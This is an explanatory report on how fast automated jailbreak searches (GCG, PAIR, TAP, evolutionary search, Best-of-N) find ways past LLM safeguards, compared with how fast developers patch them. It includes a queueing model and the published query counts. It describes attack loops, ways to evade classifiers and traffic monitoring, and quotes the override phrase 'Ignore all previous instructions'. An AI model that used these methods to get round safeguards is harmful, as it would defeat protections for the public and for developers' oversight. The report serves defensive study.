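# How fast automated attacks find new jailbreaks and how fast defenders patch them

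## How jailbreak searches and safeguard updates work

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce what its safeguards should block, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or working malicious software. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their large language models (the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) to refuse such requests, and they add filters in case the training fails. Users have been getting past both since the first public chatbots. Programs now do much of this work. They write candidate jailbreaks, try them on a model and build on the ones that come closest to succeeding. Developers respond with patches, which are any updates meant to block a jailbreak, whether a new rule, a retrained filter or a retrained model. Whether patches can keep up depends on how fast attackers find jailbreaks and how fast developers patch them, and both speeds are harder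 to state than they seem.

In *Explained*, a November 2026 article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Kumari traces models' vulnerability to jailbreaks to a conflict in training between following instructions and refusing some of them. Safety training may not cover every way of framing a forbidden request. Models also vary in their replies, so a prompt that fails once may work when repeated or slightly reworded. This trial and error is tedious for a person, but a program can repeat it thousands of times.

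### Prompts, techniques and universal jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" can mean a specific prompt that gets a model to give one harmful answer, or a technique for building such prompts. Techniques include wrapping the request in role-play, disguising it through translation, and approaching it over several harmless-looking turns. A single technique often fails against a well-defended model, so attackers combine several.

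A universal jailbreak is one technique, or one fixed combination of techniques, that works across most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cyberattack. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests safeguards, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares such a jailbreak to a reusable key. FAR.AI's staff collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and wrote software to combine them. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the combinations yielded hundreds of distinct universal jailbreaks on two leading models and none on two others.

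Anthropic uses "universal" more loosely, for a method that can "very broadly" bypass a model's safeguards, and doesn't fix the share of requests it must work on. Two organisations could therefore test the same method and disagree about whether it is universal. The category still matters because an attacker with a universal jailbreak can reuse it instead of searching for a new prompt for each question. Serious harm usually takes many steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to work for all of them.

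### The layers a request passes through

Developers combine several safeguards. For Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring.

Access controls determine who can use a model. In safety training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it declines dangerous requests. Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller, that read incoming requests or outgoing replies and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules. Anthropic says these rules allow its model to help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of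 jailbreak attempts from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

The next generation works in two stages. A lightweight probe checks the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%. OpenAI also guards its GPT-5 models with a layered pipeline, and Google DeepMind has pledged to deploy one (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025).

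In offline monitoring, the developer searches past traffic for patterns of misuse and can then close the accounts responsible. An attacker who needs ten thousand tries is much more likely to be caught this way than one who needs ten.

Any classifier will also block some harmless requests (false positives), and developers accept a certain number on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic graded every jailbreak of Fable 5 that it knew of at the end of June as minor. The company was assessing its own system, but the idea behind the margin is sound enough, because an attacker's early successes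 should unlock only material that matters little and give the developer a warning.

Filters on the final reply are less effective for agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and keep a memory over many steps. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 attacks and 63 defences, ran their own experiments, and found that a defence could suppress the unsafe final answer while the planning, memory or tool use behind it remained unsafe.

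### The attacker's cycle

Most successful attacks use the same loop, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) divides into four steps: propose, score, select, and update. The attacker writes a batch of candidate prompts, sends them to the target, and scores the replies, often with another language model as the judge. The attacker then keeps the best candidates and uses what it learned from them to write the next batch. A person can run this loop by hand, but in an automated search a program runs it. Search methods differ mainly in how they carry out the propose and update steps.

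How the loop runs depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward compliance. A black-box attacker sees only replies, as anyone with an ordinary account does. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls attacks that rely on white-box calculations still unreliable and recommends methods that work on the text directly, so hiding a model's internals protects it less than it seems to. Black-box search also has drawbacks. Mia and colleagues list common limitations of attacks through the user's channel, including heavy use of queries or computing, a need for auxiliary models and poor transfer to models with strong safety training.

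An attacker can reuse earlier work after a patch. The attacking half of *DARWIN*, a laboratory system from July 2026, keeps a pool of strategies and a table of probabilities for which strategy to try after another fails. If the defender blocks one strategy, the rest of the pool is still there. The attacker may also need only a mutation, a change to a known jailbreak that lets it work again. Any claim about patching has to account for adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the defence in place.

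*The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that a defence cannot count as robust if any adaptive version of the loop defeats it. Probably no deployed safeguard meets that standard, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance. But a safeguard that falls short can still be expensive to beat, so the useful measures are how long the loop takes and how much it costs.

### The defender's cycle

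The developer has more steps to get through, and people stand in most of them.

A company can't patch a jailbreak until it learns that the jailbreak exists. Malicious attackers have no reason to report one, so the company has to learn of it from its own testers, monitoring, or outside researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. When a report is handled this way, the developer may never start work on a fix.

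Next, someone must judge how serious the jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft scale rates a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a similar framework in November 2026. This first version is open for comment until December 21, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Severity affects how fast defenders respond, and Anthropic says that for the worst class of jailbreak it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its draft scale also lets graders raise the rating of a jailbreak that exploits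 a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

Defenders then build the fix, check it for false positives and deploy it. In the case of Fable 5, for example, Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's cyber safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, trained a new classifier against the behaviour it described, and deployed it. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic accepted and has promised to reduce. Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that it triggers on far fewer harmless requests. Because some updates, like this one, reduce false positives rather than block jailbreaks, the number of safeguard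 updates is a poor measure of the number of patches.

Laboratory versions of this cycle skip the slowest parts, such as filing reports and arguing over severity. In *DARWIN*, a guard model trains each round on the examples that the attacking side has just produced, whereas real attackers do not share the jailbreaks they find.

The developer of a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's own servers) has an advantage in deploying safeguards because a new classifier applies to every user as soon as it goes live, without anyone installing anything. The developer can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all users after the export-control order of June 12, 2026.

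Developers can patch a model they host, but they cannot patch the copies people have made of a model whose weights were released. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model privately without a classifier or monitoring, and retrain it until it stops refusing. The developer may publish a safer version later but cannot recall the old one, so a jailbreak that works on the released copy will keep working on it permanently.

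### Why the two speeds are hard to compare

Researchers report the speed of attacks in queries, dollars, machine time or hours of expert work, which are hard to convert into one another. FAR.AI's leaderboard puts the cost of a universal jailbreak across all its domains at $58 for the weakest model tested and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. Cost doesn't determine how long an attack takes, because an attacker who runs a hundred copies of a search in parallel may pay about the same as for one long search and finish far sooner, unless the developer limits the traffic.

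A failed search gives only a lower bound on the time needed to find a jailbreak, and only for the search method used. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests it published on July 29, 2026. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks.

Patch latency should be measured in days from a jailbreak's first working use to the deployment of an effective patch. Usually only the attacker knows the date of first use. Public accounts tend to count from a report or a public event, as Anthropic's does with the government's order, and this later starting date generally makes patching look faster than it was.

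Even an exact patch latency doesn't measure what the patch blocks. A developer could close almost any jailbreak within an hour by blocking a whole subject, but this would also block legitimate questions about it. Patch speeds are therefore comparable only at similar false positive rates. A developer could also block only the exact prompt in the report and leave close variants working, so patch coverage matters too. Coverage is the share of related, still unseen jailbreaks that the patch also closes. Anthropic's 99% figure applies to the technique that Amazon reported and doesn't measure how well the new classifier blocks variants of it.

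Sources disagree about how much coverage a developer can expect. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject this, arguing that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right, an attacker who produces a new mutation every hour stays ahead of a company that patches every week. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, many of those mutations belong to a family that the last patch already blocked, so the attacker gains much less from speed.

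Evolutionary biologists use the Red Queen hypothesis to describe contests like the one between attackers and defenders. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen presented fossil evidence that the members of a group go extinct at a roughly constant rate, however long they have already existed. He proposed that each species' adaptations make life harder for the species around it, which adapt in turn. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*).

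In a Red Queen race over jailbreaks, attackers and developers would both keep improving and neither would gain a lasting advantage. That would be a fairly good result for a developer who is much slower than the attackers. The worse possibility is that automated search mutates prompts into new jailbreaks so quickly that each patch is out of date by the time it is released. Whether patching still works depends on more than the ratio of the two speeds, because a slow developer can keep up if each patch blocks a whole family of jailbreaks.

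## Theory of when a faster attacker wins

A developer can make up for slow patches with broader ones, and the simple model below illustrates by how much. Most of its numbers are round figures chosen to show how speed and coverage trade off, and they don't describe any particular company.

### How many jailbreaks are open at once

Let λ be the rate at which attackers find new working jailbreaks, and τ the mean time each one works before defenders patch it. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives λτ as the average number of jailbreaks open at any moment. For example, if ten customers arrive at a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop has five customers in it on average. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, as long as the average rate and the mean time are stable.

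An attacker needs only one open jailbreak, so the chance that none is open matters more than the average number open. If discoveries occur at random and independently of one another, that chance is e^(−λτ).

Suppose attackers find a jailbreak every 7 hours and each one stays open for 24 hours. Later sections explain where these figures come from. Then λτ is 24/7, or about 3.4, and the chance that no jailbreak is open is about 3%. If attackers instead found one every 70 hours, λτ would be 0.34 and that chance would be about 71%.

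Only the product of the discovery rate and the patch time matters here, so patching twice as fast helps a developer exactly as much as making jailbreaks twice as hard to find. If attackers find a jailbreak every 7 hours, a developer relying on speed alone would have to close each one in under 5 hours to have none open half of the time. To have none open 95% of the time, the developer would have to close each one in about 22 minutes, which is too little time to release a patch that people have to review.

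Small changes in the assumptions change these results considerably. If a developer releases one patch a day that fixes every jailbreak found since the previous patch, each jailbreak stays open for 12 hours on average rather than 24. The average number open falls to 1.7, and none is open about 28% of the time, mostly just after a patch. Discoveries may also come in clusters, because one new technique can yield many prompts. Clustering doesn't change the average number open, but it lengthens the gaps between discoveries, so the formula understates how often no jailbreak is open.

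A more serious problem is that τ is a mean, so a few long-lived jailbreaks can dominate it. If the developer closes nine out of ten jailbreaks within a day but doesn't hear about the tenth for 90 days, τ is about ten days and roughly 34 jailbreaks are open at any time. The developer would then gain much more from finding the tenth sooner than from patching the other nine faster.

### Why coverage can matter more than speed

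So far each patch closes one jailbreak and leaves the attackers' search as productive as it was. Now let g be the patch coverage, measured here as the share of attackers' future finds that the patch closes in advance. Let a be the attackers' improvement over one patch cycle, whether from better search programs, cheaper computing or more people trying. The rate of finds in the next cycle is then:

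λ(next) = λ(1 − g)(1 + a)

The rate of finds falls only if (1 − g)(1 + a) is less than 1, which means g must be greater than a/(1 + a). If attackers get 10% better each cycle, a patch has to cover just over 9% of their future finds. If they get twice as good each cycle, it has to cover more than half. In the Red Queen race, g equals a/(1 + a) and the rate of finds stays constant.

The table starts from one find every 7 hours and a patch time of 24 hours, and shows the position after ten patches.

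| Coverage per patch (g) | Attacker improvement per cycle (a) | Rate of finds, compared with the start | Chance that none is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 3% | 91% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% | 78% |
| 30% | 43% | about 100% | 3% |
| 1% | 0 | 90% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 235% | 0.03% |

If coverage is 30% and attackers don't improve, ten patches raise the chance of having no open jailbreaks from 3% to 91%, even if each patch still takes 24 hours. To get the same result through speed alone, the developer would have to cut the patch time to about 40 minutes. At 1% coverage, ten patches barely raise that chance.

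Patching speed still matters because slower patching gives attackers more time to improve between patches. If attackers get 1% better every day, a developer who patches daily needs about 1% coverage per patch to keep up, while one who patches weekly needs nearly 7%.

The weakest assumption is that g stays the same from patch to patch. Early patches may close the large, obvious families of jailbreaks, and later ones may close less. The developer also creates new openings for jailbreaks with every new model, tool or feature, which has the same effect in this equation as attackers getting better.

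### Sparse and dense vulnerabilities

Security researchers have argued for two decades about whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities, the programming mistakes that let an attacker into a computer system, makes software any safer. This amounts to a debate about the size of g.

When the US government was debating whether its intelligence agencies should report the vulnerabilities they discovered or keep them as weapons, Schneier (2014) argued in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them* that the answer depends on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, every fix removes one that an enemy might have used. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing those the Americans find barely slows the Chinese down. Geer (2015) wrote in *The Undiscovered* that removing one vulnerability out of six is a real improvement,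 while removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value.

In the model, if a program has N equally findable flaws and a patch removes one of them, g is 1/N. For Geer's two cases, g is 17% and less than 0.02%. A patch that removes k flaws has a coverage of k/N, so coverage can be high either because few flaws exist or because each patch is broad.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea*, tested whether searchers were using up a limited supply of vulnerabilities. If they were, the rate of discovery in any given release should have declined as it aged. He took a public database of vulnerabilities as it stood in May 2003, worked out when each flaw had first shipped, and was left with 1,391 usable cases. In the four program versions he examined, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, he found no decline that he considered reliable. When he grouped flaws by the year they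 first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even with assumptions tilted towards depletion, the supply took two and a half or three and a half years to halve (the paper gives both figures), and he could not rule out that it wasn't shrinking.

Rescorla couldn't measure how hard people were searching for vulnerabilities, so rising effort might have hidden a shrinking supply. Later studies with longer records of a single program did find depletion. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* followed the OpenBSD operating system through fifteen versions over seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence of a decline. The decline was slower and started later than Ozment had first estimated in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues,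 extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. It found that both programs became more secure with age, though developers were not necessarily writing safer new code.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) reconciles much of this disagreement. Flaws are sparse within one heavily examined project, so fixing them helps that project, but people keep writing new code with new flaws. The remaining dispute is over how scarce vulnerabilities are. Geer thought they were scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the market, while *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) concludes that any modern deployed software always has more to be found.

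The optimists' best evidence yet came in April 2026, when Mozilla released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that the defects are finite and that defenders will finally be able to find them all. (A zero-day is a flaw that the defender doesn't yet know about.) Mozilla's reasons are that people designed the browser in modules so that others could understand it, and that none of the bugs so far was beyond an elite human researcher. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can get patches to users quickly. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a LessWrong forum post, also predicts that defence will win in the long run, after a rough 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too slowly.

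That last difficulty mostly disappears for jailbreaks of a hosted model, because the developer's patch reaches everyone at once. Much of Rescorla's case against hunting for flaws disappears too. He worried that publishing a fix tells attackers about a hole that many users will leave open for months, but noted that the balance could change if vendors were able to fix flaws without disclosing them. A company can do this by retraining a classifier on its own servers.

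Mozilla's argument for finiteness applies less well to language models. Firefox is a large but readable body of code, whereas nobody designed a language model's billions of weights to be readable, and the attacker's input can be any text. But a retrained classifier can block thousands of related prompts, which few software fixes could match. So even if the number of possible jailbreaks is enormous, g may not be small. Schneier's older point about uneven distribution also matters, because attackers find the easy flaws first and often find the same ones. For example, Heartbleed, a hole in encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently discovered it within two days of each other. A patch that closes the few families of jailbreaks attackers are most likely to hit will therefore cut λ by much more than those families' share of all possible jailbreaks.

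### Vassilev's proof that guardrails are never complete

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has argued that the supply of jailbreaks never runs out. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026, extends the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel proved that no finite set of mathematical rules can derive every mathematical truth.

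Vassilev's argument begins with the set of prompts that a policy forbids, which is infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. He then imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

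Now suppose the checker could verify one of these truths for a very large n. Someone could write a program that goes through pairs of forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts one, then outputs that pair's prompt. The program would be short, since the only part that grows with n is the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. So a program much shorter than n bits would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify every truth about forbidden prompts. Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but still too large to test them all.

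He concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't fully establish this. The truths that the checker cannot verify are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that outputs it. The prompt in the proof even belongs to a set that Vassilev defines as the prompts the policy blocks. A filter that refused every request would let no jailbreak through, so any proof that all filters fail has to include some requirement that the filter stay useful.

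Two papers from November 2026 address this requirement, though both concern the programs or plans that AI agents carry out rather than chat prompts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, and that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches a similar impossibility result but describes a way around part of it. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable set of plans that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must forbid, and it can reject the doubtful cases in between. Anthropic's safety margin applies the same idea in practice.

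Experience with deployed models suggests that Vassilev is right, but his conclusion is only that some jailbreaks remain. It would hold whether attackers found one jailbreak an hour or one a century, so it doesn't determine λ. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find jailbreaks, and he expects new rules to make their work harder because prompts that beat the old policy may fail against the new one.

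In NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, from June 2026, he therefore recommends that defenders constantly attack their own systems to find new prompts before attackers do, continuously update against whatever they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attacker gets through. The aim is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Mozilla similarly describes the traditional goal of browser security as making exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets can afford them.

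The rate at which attackers find jailbreaks, λ, equals the rate at which they spend money divided by the price of each find. FAR.AI's price range for a universal jailbreak runs from $58 to more than $14,000. An attacker spending $1,000 a month would find about 17 a month at the low end of that range and wait at least 14 months for one at the high end.

### When attacks are cheaper than defences

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) argues from the history of computer security that defenders cannot stay ahead in an arms race if new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences. It suggests that jailbreaks fit this pattern. Bloggers with no special resources kept lists of working jailbreaks, and other language models could generate more automatically, while defences took substantial effort and generalised poorly. The phrase "Ignore all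 previous instructions" overrode the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

Williams-King and colleagues draw their main historical parallel with memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites parts of a computer's memory that it should never reach. It accounts for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Decades of patches and defences have not ended it, because languages such as C and C++ don't keep data and instructions strictly apart. Language models have the same weakness, since the text a user types is also a command. The paper's authors point out that the effective approach to memory corruption is to prevent it from the start, by writing software in a language that rules such errors out or by proving the code correct. They predict that attackers will keep winning against language models until developers find defences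 with a similarly firm basis, which they expect to require heavy investment up front.

Fixes do cost more than attacks, but who wins also depends on how many future jailbreaks each fix blocks. Suppose every fix costs a thousand times as much as the attack that prompted it. If fixes block almost no future jailbreaks, the developer needs endless fixes and loses. If each fix blocks 30% of future jailbreaks and attackers don't improve, ten fixes would raise the cost of finding a jailbreak about 35 times, from $58 to roughly $2,050. If each fix blocks 1%, ten fixes would raise it only to $64. The developer also has far more money than most attackers, and pays for each fix only once to protect all its users.

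In these terms, a safe programming language is a patch with very high coverage of one family of flaws and none of the rest. Mozilla, which has led the industry in adopting one such language, Rust, reports that Rust prevents only some classes of vulnerability, though very common ones, and that it can't stop to rewrite decades of older code. Much of the evidence in Williams-King and colleagues' argument also dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns what models had learned to refuse, before companies added the layers of classifiers that now surround the most capable models. The spread of prices on FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that a developer can change the ratio of costs a great deal, even without the fundamental redesign that Williams-King and colleagues call for.

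### What researchers need to measure

To apply the model to a real system, researchers need estimates of λ, τ, g and a.

Any report of λ has to include the effort behind it. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post from the maintainer of the widely used software tool curl, describes security reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI, and a larger share of them proving real. The rate rose because more people were searching the code with better tools, not because the code suddenly got worse. Similarly, a rise in the number of jailbreaks found per month could, on its own, mean either weaker defenses or more effort spent searching.

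The main risk in estimating τ is a biased sample. Researchers can time only the jailbreaks that have been reported and fixed, so the average omits those still open, which are likely to include the longest-lived.

Researchers can estimate g by running the same search at the same cost before and after a patch. If the search finds ten jailbreaks before and seven after, the patch covers 30% of what that search would have found. The safeguard must have the same false positive rate in both runs.

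Geer suggests borrowing a method from wildlife biology to estimate how many flaws are left. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go, then catches 62 and finds that 6 have marks. About a tenth of the second catch is marked, so the first catch was about a tenth of the pond's frogs, and the pond holds roughly 400. Two independent teams of testers could do the same with jailbreaks. A large overlap between their lists would mean that the supply is small. The method assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch, but some jailbreaks are easier to find than others. The teams would also first have to agree on when two differently worded prompts count as the same jailbreak.

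That leaves a, which researchers could measure by running this year's search programs against last year's safeguards. Developers are best placed to do this, because outsiders usually lose access to an old classifier the day the company replaces it.

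## Laboratory measurements of how fast automated attacks find jailbreaks

Since 2023, researchers have timed automated searches for jailbreaks in the laboratory, nearly always against a model that does not change during the experiment. Without patches, such a test measures λ, the rate at which a search finds jailbreaks, at a known level of effort. Published results range from about ten to several hundred thousand queries per jailbreak, mainly because search programs get different kinds of feedback and some models resist far better than others.

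### Suffixes guided by gradients

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack that dozens of later methods build on. GCG adds a short string of text, called a suffix, to the end of an unchanged harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has started to comply usually continues. At each step, it calculates gradients to estimate how replacing each token (a word or word fragment) in the suffix would change the chance of agreement. It then tests a sample of the most promising replacements on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

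GCG needs the model's weights to calculate gradients, so it runs only on models that the attacker can download. Computing power limits its speed. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG took about 256,000 queries and 1.8 hours per harmful request on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. All of those queries go to the attacker's own copy of the model, so a company monitoring its traffic sees none of them.

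One search can also produce a suffix that works on many requests, so even a slow search can take little time per request. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and on 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B.

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, which makes them easy to recognise. In Chao and colleagues' tests, a filter that rejects improbable text cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 56% to 3%. The filter therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though this assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to it.

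### Attacker models that rewrite the prompt

Chao and colleagues designed Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) to work without access to the target model's internals. One language model attacks another, and whenever a judge finds the target's reply harmless, the attacker model uses the whole exchange to write a new prompt. The prompts are ordinary prose, and the filter that nearly stopped GCG only reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 88% to 81%.

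PAIR needs far fewer queries than GCG because its attacker is a language model that has already learned many ways of persuading and can use each reply to choose what to try next. Its speed depends on how quickly the attacker and target models generate text and on how readily the attacker model complies. GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker than Mixtral, a smaller open model, and the authors suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training was part of the reason. Continuing a conversation helped little, since most successes came on the first or second prompt and the attacker model started repeating itself in very long conversations. The search therefore works best as many short conversations, which can run at the same time.

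PAIR took an average of 10 queries and 34 seconds to jailbreak Vicuna-13B, at an average cost of less than three cents. It succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, with about 24 queries per success. It succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2, both of which had heavier safety training.

These query counts exclude failed searches, which PAIR stopped after 90 queries. Counting those searches, an attacker would have needed an average of about 120 queries for each successful jailbreak of GPT-4. For Llama-2, including them raises the average from 56 queries to about 2,200.

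*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more efficient version of this search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). The attacker model writes several variants at each step, and an evaluator model removes weak variants before they reach the target. The program then branches again from the prompts that got the best replies. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries per request, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with 37.7. That is 32 queries per success for TAP and 63 for PAIR. On the later GPT-4o, the success rates were 94% for TAP and 78% for PAIR.

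Mehrotra and colleagues also tested the method without branching and without pruning. Removing branching cut success on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning left success within 12 points of the full method but nearly doubled the number of queries. Pruning therefore matters most to an attacker who has to avoid notice, because it moves much of the trial and error off the target's servers.

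### Evolutionary rewriting

Evolutionary searches keep a population of prompts. The program alters or combines them, scores the results and builds the next generation from the best. It needs only a score for each prompt, though a finer-grained score helps because it separates prompts that nearly worked from those that failed completely. Speed depends on the size of the population, the number of generations and the quality of the starting prompts.

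An early black-box attack produced prompts that were partly unreadable, and *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) notes that researchers expected filters to block them easily. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, both from 2023, write readable prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues class AutoDAN with the attacks that need access to a model's internals. GPTFuzzer needs only the model's replies. It is based on fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs. It uses a language model to alter the prompts, but it has to start from jailbreaks that already work.

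That requirement hinders attackers much less after a patch than against an unfamiliar model, because they can start from jailbreaks that have only just stopped working. Evolutionary search is therefore most dangerous to a developer who patches narrowly.

### Repeated random variation

Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request that leave it readable, sends each version to the target model and stops at the first harmful reply. It doesn't learn from earlier attempts, so an attacker can send all the versions at once. Only the price of queries and the developer's rate limits slow the attack down.

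Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested this crude method on leading models using 159 harmful requests. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 41% with up to 100 variations per request and 78% with up to 10,000. On GPT-4o, a run with up to 100 tries cost $9 and reached a 50% success rate.

Success rose with the number of tries in a fairly regular way. If S is the success rate and N is the number of tries, the results roughly fit a power law:

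−log S = cN^(−b)

Here c and b are constants for each model. The formula describes steeply diminishing returns. A curve through the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet results would reach 90% success only at about 220,000 tries. Returns diminish partly because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed within the first few tries, so most later tries go to a shrinking group of hard ones.

Developers could use such a curve to estimate what a better-funded attacker would achieve. Hughes and colleagues predicted final success rates from the first 1,000 tries with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, but their predictions were consistently too low for the models that proved weakest. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the results follow a clean power law. It also suggests that the limited size of the test sets explains the much faster gains other researchers reported at very high N. Forecasts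 far beyond the tested range, including the 220,000 above, are therefore rough.

The number of tries can also mislead. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a Best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the tries differ, either because the program changes the prompt or because the target varies its replies. Sending the same prompt a thousand times to a model that always gives the same answer counts as only one try. The paper recommends that researchers report how many distinct replies they received.

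When Hughes and colleagues resent successful Best-of-N prompts, only about 20% of the replies were harmful. Blocking those exact prompts would achieve almost nothing, because the attacker can generate more at random. The developer would have to make the model less sensitive to small changes in prompts.

### The older figures side by side

The table collects the published results from before 2025. The last column, calculated from those results, includes failed searches and assumes that each one used all its allowed queries.

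| Search and target | Year | Requests on which it succeeded | Published effort | Queries per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna-13B | 2023–24 | 56% | 256,000 queries and 1.8 hours per request | about 457,000 |
| PAIR on Vicuna-13B | 2023–24 | 88% | 10 queries, 34 seconds and $0.03 per success | about 22 |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 2023–24 | 48% | 24 queries per success | about 120 |
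| PAIR on Llama-2 | 2023–24 | 4% | 56 queries per success | about 2,200 |
| PAIR on Claude 2 | 2023–24 | 0% | up to 90 queries per request | no success |
| TAP on GPT-4 | 2023–24 | 90% | 29 queries per request | 32 |
| Best-of-N on GPT-4o | 2024 | 50% | up to 100 tries per request, $9 for the run | under 200 |
| Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 78% | up to 10,000 tries per request | under 13,000 |

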